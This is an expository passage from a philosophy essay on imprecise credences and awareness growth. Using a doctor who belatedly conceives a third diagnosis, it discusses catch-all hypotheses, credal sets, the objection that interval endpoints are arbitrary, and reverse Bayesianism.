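# Imprecise credences as a response to unawareness

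## Unconceived hypotheses and sets of probabilities

Imprecise credences are degrees of belief that span a range of values. On the standard Bayesian account of rational belief, a person has a credence in every proposition she considers, which is a single number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Her credences obey the laws of probability, so those in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. Critics think that many opinions are too inexact for a single number, and they represent such an opinion with a set of probability functions. Some philosophers have suggested the same treatment for hypotheses that a person has not yet thought of, or has only just thought of, where she often has little basis for judging how plausible they are.

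A doctor, for example, examines a patient and considers two mutually exclusive diagnoses, A and B. She gives A a credence of 0.6 and B 0.4. That evening, with no new test results, she thinks of a third diagnosis, C, which excludes both of the others. C now needs some credence, so the total for A and B has to come down, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

Until that evening the doctor was uncertain between A and B and unaware of C. Someone who is uncertain has the possibilities in view and spreads her confidence over them. Someone who is unaware of a possibility fails to conceive of it at all, so she has no attitude to it, not even a low credence. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the gap with an Australian conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that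 may eat it. She is uncertain whether the moth will eat the cactus. It never crosses her mind that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (In the historical case, in the 1920s, the moth did its job.)

Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision in front of her without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test, the early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they lacked the concepts for it, and our doctor was unaware of C even if she learned about it in medical school and it merely slipped her mind. Although the doctor's case might be called a lapse, Steele and Stefánsson treat the two alike because in both the person leaves a possibility out of her reasoning about what to do. They use the usual term, "awareness growth", for coming to entertain a proposition one had not entertained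 before.

### Why conditioning cannot admit a new hypothesis

Bayesians have a rule for changing credences, which is to condition on the evidence. On learning E, a person's new credence in any proposition X should equal her old credence in X given E:

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

The rule cannot give the doctor a positive credence in C. Her credences in A and B add up to 1, and C is incompatible with both, so P(C) = 0. For any evidence E, P(C and E) cannot exceed P(C), so P(C | E) = 0 too. Even a biopsy that strongly supported C would leave her credence in it at zero. If she instead had no credence in C at all, which may seem more natural because she had not thought of C, then the numerator P(C and E) is undefined, and so the formula gives no value for P(C | E).

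An example in Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016) shows how badly this can go wrong. A food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. Either the kitchen takes the required precautions, in which case each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection, or it does not, and the chance is 20 per cent. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that is one in ten billion on the first hypothesis and about 0.0003 on the second. If she initially gave the two hypotheses equal probability, conditioning makes the second more than three million times as probable as the first. She becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless, even though five positives out of five would be very unlikely on either hypothesis. She then realises that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

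Conditioning could never have taken her there, and she now needs a starting credence for the new hypothesis. Her choice matters a good deal. Suppose she gives contaminated strips a credence of 1 in 100 before the tests and divides the rest equally between the two kitchens. The five positives then raise it to about 98 per cent. If she had chosen 1 in 10,000, the same results would raise it to only about 38 per cent.

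### Refinement, expansion and the catch-all

Awareness can grow by refinement, when an old possibility splits into finer ones, or by expansion, when someone becomes aware of a new possibility that is inconsistent with all the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat and has considered only whether her present rent will rise. Realising that the landlord might sell would expand her possibilities, while realising that interest rates might change would split each possibility in which she buys into one with higher rates and one without. For the doctor, discovering that A has a bacterial and a viral form would be refinement, and the two forms would share A's credence of 0.6. C arrives by expansion, and the old credences already add up to 1. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) gave its name to a popular rule for this case, which scales the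 old credences down together so that A stays one and a half times as probable as B, but doesn't determine how much credence C should get.

We can do without expansion if we suppose that the list always included a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the hypotheses one has conceived is true. If the doctor had reserved 0.1 for "something else", A and B would have had 0.54 and 0.36, and she could now take C's credence from the reserve. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson claims that all awareness growth works this way and is only a matter of drawing finer distinctions among existing possibilities. On the orthodox reading of the probability calculus, the possibilities whose probabilities total 1 are all the possibilities there are, so a new idea does not add to them. Suppose someone holding a wrapped book wonders whether it is a novel or a book of poems, and has never heard of short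 stories. If she is a coherent Bayesian, she already has a credence in its being neither. When she hears of short stories, she divides "neither" into "stories" and "something else still", just as she might divide poems into verse and prose poems.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone could grasp such a catch-all. To understand "every other way the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities, including those that by assumption she cannot articulate. They also want their model to cover people who don't suspect they are missing anything, and a catch-all misdescribes those people. They do accept a more modest placeholder for possibilities that a person suspects she has left out.

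This dispute matters less for C's weight than one might expect. If the doctor's reserve was 0.1, splitting it can give C at most 0.1. Anyone who thinks C deserves 0.3 has to conclude that the reserve was too small, and must then find a number for the reserve instead of for C.

Philosophers of science have mostly despaired of that number too. Wesley Salmon, whom de Canson quotes, wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability, because a hypothesis with no content of its own makes no predictions and so one cannot tell how well it fits the evidence. De Canson objects that one can know things about a hypothesis without knowing its content. If the giver of the book loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect neither a novel nor poems. A physicist impressed by how many successful theories have been abandoned has good reason to think that nobody has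 formulated the true one. These examples show that evidence can bear on a catch-all and that its credence should sometimes be high, but they don't show whether it should be 0.7 or 0.9. De Canson remarks that sets of probabilities deserve attention when the evidence is thin.

Wenmackers and Romeijn had already taken that route. They think it makes no sense to give the catch-all any definite prior, so they write its prior as an unspecified number τ between 0 and 1 and multiply every other credence by 1 − τ. The doctor would then have credence 0.6(1 − τ) in A and 0.4(1 − τ) in B. She can still say that A is one and a half times as probable as B, because the unknown factor cancels, but she can no longer give either a definite probability. Formally, her opinion is a set of probability assignments, one for each value of τ. In standard Bayesian theory, credences are guaranteed, roughly speaking,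 to merge with the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates, provided that it was on the list from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses this guarantee, and modifies the scheme to keep a version of it.

### Credal sets

The general theory of sets of probabilities is older than their use for unawareness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the basic definitions. Instead of one probability function p, a person has a set of them, P, which the philosopher Isaac Levi named a credal set. The set is like a committee in which each member has exact credences, and the person's opinion is that of the committee as a whole. The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest (strictly, the greatest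 lower bound and the least upper bound). The lower probability of X equals 1 minus the upper probability of not-X.

An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every member of the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the members, and each member gives yellow the remainder, so a member that gives blue 1/2 gives yellow 1/6. The separate ranges for blue and yellow omit this connection. Someone who knew only those ranges could not rule out a member that gives both colours 1/2, which is impossible when a third of the marbles are red. This is why the set of functions, rather than the list of intervals, represents the opinion.

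Updating conditions each function in the set on the evidence separately and drops any function that gave the evidence zero probability. The results form the new set. Suppose someone draws a marble and reports that it is not yellow. A function that gave blue a probability of b now gives red a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + b), which is 1/3 if b = 2/3, 1/2 if b = 1/3, and 1 if b = 0. The credence in red was exactly 1/3 before the report and ranges from 1/3 to 1 after it.

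### Policies and updateless choice

Priors matter more for agents that settle their choices in advance by adopting a policy, which is a plan with an instruction for every situation they might meet. The doctor's policy might be to treat for A and to switch to B if the fever lasts three days. People who make such plans usually feel free to reconsider as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior, even after evidence that would favour a different act. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a paper by Macé, Clifton and Kollin on commitments that future AI systems might make, explains the attraction with a game of Chicken in which the opponent moves first but can predict the agent's policy. Once the opponent has dared, the agent does better to swerve than to crash. But an opponent who predicts that the agent will dare no matter what will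 swerve, so that policy is the best one by the prior. The agent has a problem if it then conceives of a new hypothesis, such as that some opponents dare regardless, because the prior that selected its policy did not include it. The paper's remedy, open-minded updatelessness, is to go back and revise the prior itself.

### Two weights for the third diagnosis

Suppose the clinic's records suggest that about one in twenty patients who present like this one turn out to have C, which makes 0.05 a sensible credence for the doctor to have in C. The patient also has a slightly odd blood count, which the doctor had put down to chance because neither A nor B explains it. If C makes such a count eight times as probable as A and B do, the odds on C rise from 5 to 95 to 40 to 95, and its credence rises to about 0.3. If C makes the count no more probable than they do, its credence stays at 0.05. The doctor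 has no data on how often C produces such a count, and both assumptions fit what she knows. If a colleague settled on either figure, she could not point to a mistake.

A general principle doesn't settle the matter for her either. Treating all the hypotheses equally would give C a probability of 1/3, and Wenmackers and Romeijn note that anyone who wants to keep a uniform prior after adding one hypothesis to N old ones must give the new one 1/(N + 1). But the doctor never had a uniform prior, since she thought A more probable than B, and it would be strange to start treating hypotheses equally when she adds C. Macé and colleagues face the same problem in their game, where the principle of indifference would give a newly conceived type of opponent a probability of 1/2, but reasoning about how such opponents come to exist could well give a different number. They leave the choice of principle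 open.

She could split the difference at 0.175, but this would commit her to thinking C more probable than a six on one roll of a fair die, and her evidence supports neither that comparison nor the opposite one. She could instead keep the whole range, so that her credal set has a member for every weight of C from 0.05 to 0.3. If each member also keeps A and B in their old ratio, the set runs from a function with A at 0.57, B at 0.38 and C at 0.05 to one with A at 0.42, B at 0.28 and C at 0.3. C is more probable than the six on some members and less probable on others, so she has no settled view about which is more probable, and this seems to represent her opinion accurately. But the set doesn't settle some practical decisions. If a test for C is worth its cost only when C's probability exceeds 0.1, the test is worth ordering on some members and not on others, so she needs a decision rule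 for sets before she can act.

The description of the urn fixes the limits of 0 and 2/3 for blue, so anyone who believes the description must accept them. The doctor's limits of 0.05 and 0.3, by contrast, come from a rough base rate and a guess about a blood count, and a colleague could just as reasonably have said 0.03 and 0.4.

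## Whether an interval is less arbitrary than a single number

The doctor moved to an interval because she could not defend any single credence in C, but she cannot fully defend the endpoints 0.05 and 0.3 either. Whether she has gained anything depends on why she should have given up the single number.

### The argument from evidence

One of the two premises of the usual argument for credal sets is that evidence sometimes fails to single out a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger reaches into a bag and pulls out a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see how this evidence could make a credence of 0.44 that the next object will be toothpaste better than one of 0.21 or 0.78.

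A person who lacks evidence could always treat the possibilities as equally likely, but this commits her to more than it seems to. Suppose her coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every bias, and she treats every bias as equally likely. Her credence that the coin will land heads is then 0.5. But the same assumption makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely in 100 tosses, so her credence in fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, or 0.168. She has to think this very slightly more probable than rolling a one with a fair die (0.167). In a passage quoted in Carr's *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, the philosopher James Joyce doubts that anyone who knows nothing about a coin could have grounds for so fine a comparison. Carr rejects the conclusion he draws from this.

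The other premise is that a person's credence should not go beyond what is supported by her evidence and the principles she accepts, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, calls a version of this the character matching principle, which says that imprecise evidence calls for an imprecise credence. He assumes it, and says he knows of no argument for or against it. When the evidence fails to single out a number, this premise is needed to conclude that a person should have a credal set containing all the eligible numbers. Without it, one could also conclude, as some philosophers do, that she may adopt whichever of them she likes.

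Defenders of precise credences reply that an opinion includes both the number and how easily evidence would change it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will still have a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss after seeing it land heads once. If she had instead spread her credence evenly over all the possible biases, that one toss would raise her credence in heads from 0.5 to 2/3. A precise Bayesian can therefore distinguish having little evidence from having a lot. This is a good reply to the complaint that precise credences don't show how much evidence they are based on. But the person who spread her credence evenly still has a definite answer to the question about 17 heads and the die, and the complaint there was that she should not have one.

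### Evidence too slight to settle a comparison

The doctor's credal set leaves her with no view on whether C is more probable than a six on a fair die, which is different from thinking the two equally probable. Suppose she learns that the patient has been travelling where C is a little more common, and that this multiplies the odds on C by 1.1. If she had thought C exactly as probable as the six, she would now have to think it more probable, with a credence of 0.18. On the credal set, her lowest credence in C rises from 0.05 to about 0.055 and her highest from 0.3 to 0.32. The probability of a six, 1/6, still lies between them, so she remains undecided. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, after cases in which someone torn between two goods remains torn when one of them gets slightly better.

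She has responded to the news, since every member of her set has moved, and enough evidence of the same kind would settle which of the two is likelier. The lowest member passes 1/6 when the odds on C have grown by a factor of more than 3.8, which takes fifteen independent pieces of evidence as strong as the travel history. A smaller change, cutting the odds by a little more than half, brings the highest member below 1/6. The interval therefore shows, as 0.175 would not, that it would take more evidence to convince her that C is the likelier of the two than to convince her that it is the less likely.

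This seems a sensible response to weak evidence on a hard question, but it means that some research will not help her. Even if she checked the clinic's records and became certain that the base rate was exactly 0.05, she would still be undecided because of her ignorance about the blood count.

### The endpoint objection

If the doctor had set her lower limit at 0.04, she would have needed seventeen pieces of evidence rather than fifteen. The point at which she makes up her mind therefore depends on a figure she cannot defend. She cannot justify choosing 0.05 to 0.3 over 0.04 to 0.35, so she has made two unsupported choices, where someone who states a single credence makes one. Carr raises the same problem about the toothpaste. Anyone who thinks rationality requires an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 has to explain what would be wrong with 0.2 to 0.80001. If the evidence is too murky to pick out one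 number, it also seems too murky to pick out two.

Carr considers two quick ways out and blocks both. A defender of intervals could be permissive and allow either interval. But then a defender of precise credences can be permissive too, and allow both 0.1 and 0.2 as credences in C, so the interval has lost its advantage. Alternatively, she could require an interval from 0 to 1 whenever a person does not know the objective chances. Almost nobody knows an exact chance outside a textbook, so people would have that interval for nearly everything they were unsure of, which is absurd. (So wide an interval may also never narrow, a problem that belongs with the question of how wide intervals should be.)

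Still, the arbitrariness of a person's opinion is better measured by how many questions her choice of figures decides than by how many figures she has to choose. A credence of 0.175 in C settles whether C is more probable than each event of known probability, including those with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.3, where she has no grounds for an answer. Choosing the interval from 0.05 to 0.3 over the interval from 0.04 to 0.35 affects only comparisons with events whose probability lies between 0.04 and 0.05 or between 0.3 and 0.35. For example, the test for C is worth its cost if C's probability exceeds 0.1. Both intervals leave open whether to order the test, while a credence of 0.175 favours ordering it and an equally defensible credence of 0.08 does not.

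The interval therefore confines the unsupported verdicts to two bands near its ends. How much this helps depends on how far the ends could reasonably vary. The colleague who would have said 0.03 and 0.4 disagrees with the doctor over bands with a total width of 0.12, about half the width of her interval. If a colleague could just as reasonably have said 0.01 and 0.6, the bands would be wider in total than the interval itself, and the doctor would have gained very little by stating an interval.

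### Vague limits

Perhaps nobody should take the ends of the interval literally. Lyon treats a credal set as an imperfect model of a credence that is itself vague, and that ought to be vague when the evidence is. The clinic's records suggest that *about* one in twenty such patients have C, and such evidence cannot support a sharp lower limit. In an analogy Lyon quotes, David Christensen observes that we might describe Lake Champlain as stretching from one exact latitude to another. The lake has no exact southernmost point, but the description is far more accurate than a single latitude in the middle. Patrick Maher objected that the edges of some credences, such as the probability of intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, are much less definite than the shores of a lake. Lyon agrees about that case and takes it as a reason to look for better models.

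This suggests a distinction between two kinds of arbitrariness. Epistemic arbitrariness is favouring one credence over another when neither one's evidence nor one's principles give any reason to. Formalization arbitrariness is only making an opinion that is vague at the edges exact in order to calculate with it. The need to formalize an opinion does not justify epistemic arbitrariness. On this defence, the doctor would be epistemically arbitrary if she settled on 0.175, but she is merely formalizing when she writes 0.05 instead of 0.04.

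But some of her doubts about the limits concern her assumptions, not rounding. The upper limit of 0.3 rests on her assumption that C makes the odd blood count at most eight times as probable as A and B do. If C could make it twenty times as probable, the upper limit would be 0.51. Whether to take twenty seriously is a question about blood counts, and she needs a standard for how much support an assumption must have before she includes it in the set.

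A critic will say that any such standard is as ungrounded as a precise credence. The doctor expects the sun to rise tomorrow partly because she prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones, and that preference rests on intuition. Her hunch that twentyfold is far-fetched looks like a weaker intuition of the same kind. If she trusts the strong intuition but suspends judgement where she has only weak ones, she must explain where she draws the line. Defenders of credal sets answer that a preference for simplicity is a principle of reasoning, which a person can endorse on reflection. A hunch about blood counts is different, they say, because she should trust it only as far as she has reason to think it accurate. They admit they have no exact rule for weighing principles against one another and that careful people may draw the line in different places. If so, the vagueness of the limits cannot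 fully answer the objection, because the limits depend partly on a contestable judgement about evidence.

### Graded membership

The set's boundary would matter less if functions could belong to the set to different degrees. Lyon calls this a fuzzy credal set. For his own credence in rain, he draws a smooth curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 1, with its peak at 0.8, so that 0.69 and 0.7 belong to almost the same degree. He insists that these degrees are not probabilities that a given function is the right one. Similarly, a shade of orange might be red to degree 0.6 without there being a 60 per cent chance that it is red. Susanna Rinard objects that this still leaves a sharp boundary, because there will be a lowest probability that belongs to the set to any degree at all. Lyon's curve avoids this by covering the whole range, but he concedes that he could not defend its exact shape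 against a slightly different one.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, uses several nested sets of probability functions. The doctor might have an inner set on which C's probability runs from 0.1 to 0.2, a middle set from 0.05 to 0.3, and an outer set from 0.02 to 0.6. She is more confident of a judgement if it holds throughout a larger set. The judgement that C is less probable than heads on a fair coin holds throughout the middle set, but the judgement that C's probability is below one in four holds throughout only the inner set, so she is more confident of the first. The higher the stakes of a decision, the larger the set she should use. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had earlier assigned each function a number for its reliability, but Hill keeps only the ordering.

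The doctor now has more boundaries to draw than before, but none of them has to mark where her opinion stops. The size of the set she uses for a given decision depends on how cautious she is, and Hill treats caution as an attitude, much like a desire. Nobody expects evidence to determine what a person wants, so it is less of a problem if her choice of size lacks evidential support, though the boundaries of the nested sets still need it.

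### Averaging the set

If the doctor can say that some members of her set are more plausible than others, she could give each member p a weight w(p), with the weights adding up to 1, and take the average:

p\*(C) = Σ w(p) × p(C)

Averaging would give her a single credence again. Carr thinks the vagueness reply leads to a single credence anyway, because the weight on a function is most naturally read as the person's credence that the function is a rational one to have on her evidence. Averaging has much in its favor. A doctor who finds 0.15 a more plausible figure for C than 0.3 knows something that the interval alone leaves out, and the average takes it into account.

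When she has no such view, she might give the members equal weight, but the result depends on how she describes what she does not know. Her credence in C depends on k, the number of times more probable C makes the blood count than A and B do. With a base rate of 0.05,

P(C) = 5k / (5k + 95) = k / (k + 19)

and k lies somewhere between 1 and 8. If she gives equal weight to equal ranges of k, her average credence in C is 1 − (19/7) × ln(27/20), or about 0.185. But she could just as well have described the same unknown by its reciprocal, u = 1/k, which is the probability of the count given A or B as a fraction of its probability given C. It lies between 1/8 and 1. If she gives equal weight to equal ranges of u, the average is (8/133) × ln(160/27), or about 0.107. Half the weight falls on values of k above 4.5 in one calculation and on values below about 1.8 in the other. C comes out more probable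 than a six on the die if she thinks in terms of k and less probable if she thinks in terms of u, although she knows exactly the same things in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general argument of this kind from Jake Chandler, that someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should also suspend judgement about its reciprocal. No single probability function can treat equal ranges of both alike, though a set of functions can.

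Someone who favors averaging could drop equal weights and ask the doctor which weights seem natural to her. If pressed for a single credence, she might say 0.12. Defenders of credal sets reply that her answer under pressure is one more piece of evidence, which she can take into account without adopting 0.12 as her credence, and that hunches about unfamiliar matters can be systematically wrong. This reply is plausible for someone who has only just thought of C. But it also casts doubt on the doctor's interval, because she relied on a hunch to exclude the twentyfold assumption. If her hunches are good enough to exclude a function altogether, it is odd that they should give her no reason to weight some of the remaining functions more than others.

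### A precise credence with doubts about it

Carr also has an alternative to the second premise of the evidential argument. When the evidence is murky, Carr thinks, a person should be uncertain which credences are rational, but she can still have a precise credence herself. The doctor might have a credence of 0.12 in C and substantial credence that some other figure is the rational one. This makes the coin comparison less troubling, because someone who thinks fewer than 17 heads slightly more probable than a one on the die need not believe that her evidence justifies the comparison, or that preferring the bet on the die would be a mistake.

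Carr adds that even if the norms of rationality do not determine a single number, it does not follow that they require an imprecise credence. If I promise you £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers and yours are borderline neon yellow, it may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but I am not obliged to pay you in some indeterminate way.

This is a serious challenge to the claim that rationality *requires* a credal set, but it is less clear that it helps the doctor, who wants to know what credence to give C. Carr declines to say which precise credence is rational in such cases, because on Carr's view one should be uncertain which it is. The doctor would still have to rely on 0.12 when she reasons and acts, and so treat C as less probable than a six, while doubting that she has any reason to.

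Some philosophers have tried to decide between the two views by asking which kind of credence is more accurate. They measure accuracy with a scoring rule, which penalises a credence for its distance from the truth. A rule is strictly proper if a person always expects her own credence to score better than any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no strictly proper rule can score credal sets with a single number. Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that accuracy favours imprecise credences only on some ways of measuring accuracy, and only with some decision rules. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* replies that accuracy arguments against credal sets fail if we take an imprecise credence to be an indeterminate one.

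Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, object that standard accuracy-based approaches would let people move back and forth between precise and imprecise credences with no new evidence. On their approach, moving arbitrarily from a precise credence to an imprecise one is always irrational, while the opposite move can be rational. If they are right, the doctor may be able to start with her interval and later settle on 0.12 for no reason, but if she starts at 0.12 she cannot move to the interval unless she learns something.

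### The record of precise forecasts

Some empirical evidence also favors precision. People who forecast political events with exact probabilities do better than chance, and the best of them do much better. Giving wide intervals instead would apparently have thrown away information they had.

In an experiment, Lyon asked 350 people, recruited online, 30 questions about events between a day and a month away, on subjects from geopolitics to the Academy Awards. For each event they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon then pooled the best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower intervals. A person whose interval was 0.4 wide got a weight of 0.6, and one whose interval was 0.1 wide got 0.9. He used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), to compare the result with a plain average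 of the best guesses. The weighting improved the score by 7.6 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.2 to 11.1. When he replaced the best guesses with the midpoints of the intervals and kept the weights, the improvement was only 4.8 per cent.

These figures give both sides some support. The widths of the intervals contained information that the best guesses lacked, so people who report only a number leave something out. But the best guesses did better than the midpoints, so the number a person picks from her interval can be better than an arbitrary one. Lyon recommends asking for both an interval and a best guess, and notes that the experiment needs repeating with other kinds of people and questions.

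Neither his results nor the record of political forecasters shows that the doctor should have a precise credence in C. Good forecasters beat random numbers, but this does not count against using an interval, because an interval is not a random number. A second decimal place improves forecasts for next month, but that is weak evidence that it would help with a hypothesis nobody had considered until this evening. The doctor's own record could be better evidence. If she had written down a best guess for every diagnosis that occurred to her late, and about 12 per cent of those she put at 0.12 had proved correct, she would have good reason to trust her next guess. She could then narrow her interval around it, and a defender of credal sets would not object, because she would have evidence for the number.

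## Extending a set of priors to a new hypothesis

The doctor's interval from 0.05 to 0.3 applies only to C. Any credence she gives C has to come from A and B, and the interval doesn't determine how much each should lose. Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that both should shrink by the same proportion. Economists devised it for precise credences and have since extended it to sets of probabilities. They disagree about whether discovering a possibility should make a person's opinions more or less precise.

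### The ratio rule and the bets behind it

Write π₀ for a person's probabilities before her awareness grows and π₁ for her probabilities afterwards. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, reverse Bayesianism requires that

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for all the events E and F that she was already aware of (F needs a positive probability, or the ratio is undefined).

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about preferences that they call awareness consistency. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between a bet that pays 2 units of utility if the patient has A and a bet that pays 3 if the patient has B, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Then she thinks of C. Both bets pay nothing if the patient has C, so she has no new reason to prefer either, and awareness consistency requires that she stay indifferent. Therefore 2π₁(A) = 3π₁(B), so A is still one and a half times as probable as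 B.

The derivation also shows why the rule can't determine C's weight. Awareness consistency covers only pairs of bets that pay the same amount if C is true, and she would rank such pairs in the same way whether C had a probability of 0.001 or 0.9. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, lists this as one of the rule's two main features. Anyone who applies the rule therefore needs a further assumption about C's weight. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), for example, a principal designs contracts for an agent whose costs are unknown, and then becomes aware that the costs could be higher than any the principal had considered. Reverse Bayesianism applies to the old cost levels, and a separate condition, "wariness", requires the principal to give at least some of the new ones a positive probability.

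The doctor filled the gap with her whole interval, and each weight c from 0.05 to 0.3 gives one member of her credal set:

P(A) = 0.6(1 − c), P(B) = 0.4(1 − c), P(C) = c

The probability of A ranges from 0.42 to 0.57 and that of B from 0.28 to 0.38, always in the old ratio. Using only the separate intervals would lose this ratio. For example, 0.42 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.2 for C fall within their intervals and add up to 1, but make A only 1.1 times as probable as B. If she keeps the whole set, she is still indifferent between the two bets above, because they have equal expected value on every member. But an even-money bet on A, which she would once have accepted gladly, is now favourable on some members and unfavourable on others.

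Sometimes the discovery that adds a possibility also rules out an old one. In a later paper with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, Karni and Vierø describe an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will return next year, and he gives the drug a 50 per cent chance of getting him back next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. This adds an outcome he had not considered, never competing again, and also convinces him that the drug cannot get him back next month. The original theorem did not allow for this, because it assumed that every state with positive probability would still have positive probability after the discovery. The later version preserves ratios only among the old states that do. If the doctor's discovery of C had also excluded B, there would be no ratio left to preserve, and the probability of A would range from 0.7 to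 0.95.

One could also describe the athlete as taking two steps. He first makes room for the new outcome and then conditions on what he has learned about the drug. *Unforeseen Evidence* generalises reverse Bayesianism by adding a conditioning step, which is not needed when the person learns only that a possibility exists. Both descriptions can end in the same probabilities, but they differ if the athlete has to decide whether to take the drug after the first step and before the second. He might then reasonably take it, because he knows that it might end his career but still thinks it might get him back next month.

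Awareness consistency is a strong assumption, and philosophers have described cases in which a new hypothesis seems to change the old ratios. There is little experimental evidence. Schipper reports that he and a co-author tested a related assumption, that becoming aware of new outcomes leaves a person's attitude to risk unchanged, and could not reject it. But their subjects only learned of extra prizes in some lotteries, which is unlikely to make anyone rethink her opinions.

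### Precise old hypotheses, ambiguous new ones

The doctor's extended set makes A and B imprecise as well as C. The theory in Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's *Ambiguity under growing awareness* (2022) rules this out. It starts with a person who has a single prior and who may become ambiguity-averse after a discovery, preferring bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. Two conditions connect her preferences before and after the discovery. Likelihood Consistency preserves the relative likelihoods of the old states, as reverse Bayesianism does. Unambiguity Consistency requires the old states to remain unambiguous, although new states may be ambiguous. A state is unambiguous if every member of the credal set gives it the same probability. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid give axioms under which her new preferences satisfy both conditions and follow maxmin expected utility, which ranks each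 option by its lowest expected utility on any member of the set.

In a variant of the doctor's case, two new diagnoses occur to her, C1 and C2. The clinic's records show that one in five such patients has neither A nor B, but not what these patients had instead. Every member of her set then assigns 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. The probability of C1 ranges from 0.05 to 0.15 across the set, and in each member the probabilities of C1 and C2 sum to 0.2.

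By the maxmin rule, a bet that pays 1 if the patient has C1 is worth 0.05 to her, as is the same bet on C2. A bet that pays 1 if the patient has either of them is worth 0.2, twice the sum. She would prefer a bet that pays 1 if the patient has A and a fair die lands on one to either the bet on C1 or the bet on C2, because its probability is 0.48/6, or 0.08, under every prior in the set. No single prior that respects the records could produce both preferences. Such a prior gives C1 and C2 a total probability of 0.2, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.1 or more, and a person with that prior would rather bet on it than on A and the die. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid interpret ambiguity aversion in this way, as a systematic preference for betting on old states over newly discovered ones.

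The theory allows much less imprecision when C is the only new diagnosis. If every member of the set gives A 0.48 and B 0.32, every member must give C exactly 0.2, because the probabilities add up to 1. This holds whatever the doctor's attitude to ambiguity and however little she knows about C. The two conditions together therefore exclude her original set.

The doctor with one new diagnosis could try to avoid this problem by counting "something else" as a second new state alongside C. C could then range from 0.05 to 0.3, with "something else" making up the rest of a fixed total of, say, 0.35. But that total is the probability that her old list was incomplete, and her evidence doesn't give her a precise figure for it. Unambiguity Consistency suits someone who, like the doctor with two new diagnoses, knows how often her list is incomplete but not which diagnosis is correct when it is. The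 doctor with one new diagnosis is mainly unsure how much probability A and B should lose, so it would be strange for her to be precise about how much they keep.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid also allow the person to begin with a set of priors instead of a single one, and they call the corresponding rule reverse full-Bayesianism. Full Bayesian updating, the usual procedure, conditions every member of a set. Reversing this procedure suggests a test for an extended set. If she conditions all its members on the old possibilities, she should get her old set back.

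Suppose the doctor had been unsure about A and B from the start, with A anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. She could combine each of her old priors with every weight for C from 0.05 to 0.3, which would put A between 0.35 and 0.665 and B between 0.21 and 0.475. Or she could give C more weight when extending the old priors that make A less probable, so that the set runs from 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.3 for C to 0.665, 0.285 and 0.05. She might do this if whatever makes her doubt A also makes C plausible. A and C have the same ranges as before, but B now varies only between 0.285 and 0.35. Both sets pass the test, because ruling out C returns A to between 0.5 and 0.7 in each. If she starts with imprecise credences, she therefore has to decide which weights for C go with which old priors, as well as the range of those weights.

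### Sets that shrink as awareness grows

On Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's account, discovery can introduce ambiguity into an opinion that had none. In *Ambiguity and awareness* (2020), Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin argue that the ambiguity comes from what a person has not yet thought of and that discovery generally reduces it.

Their construction begins with someone who is aware of every relevant proposition and has a single probability function π\* over all the ways those propositions could be true or false. Someone less aware considers only some of them. Conditioning π\* on each way the overlooked propositions could turn out gives a probability function over the propositions she does consider. Her credal set consists of these functions and all their weighted averages. Grant and colleagues call such priors coherent. Although she can't name the propositions she has missed, her opinions match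 those she would have if she knew about them.

They illustrate this with a policy-maker facing an epidemic. A cheap hygiene campaign may or may not contain the disease. She knows that its success depends partly on whether people comply, but she has not thought of household size, which also matters. The campaign is certain to work if people comply and households are small, and certain to fail if they don't comply and households are large. In the other two cases it has an even chance of working. Her only evidence is trials from other countries, whose results differ by more than chance can explain, even between populations with similar compliance.

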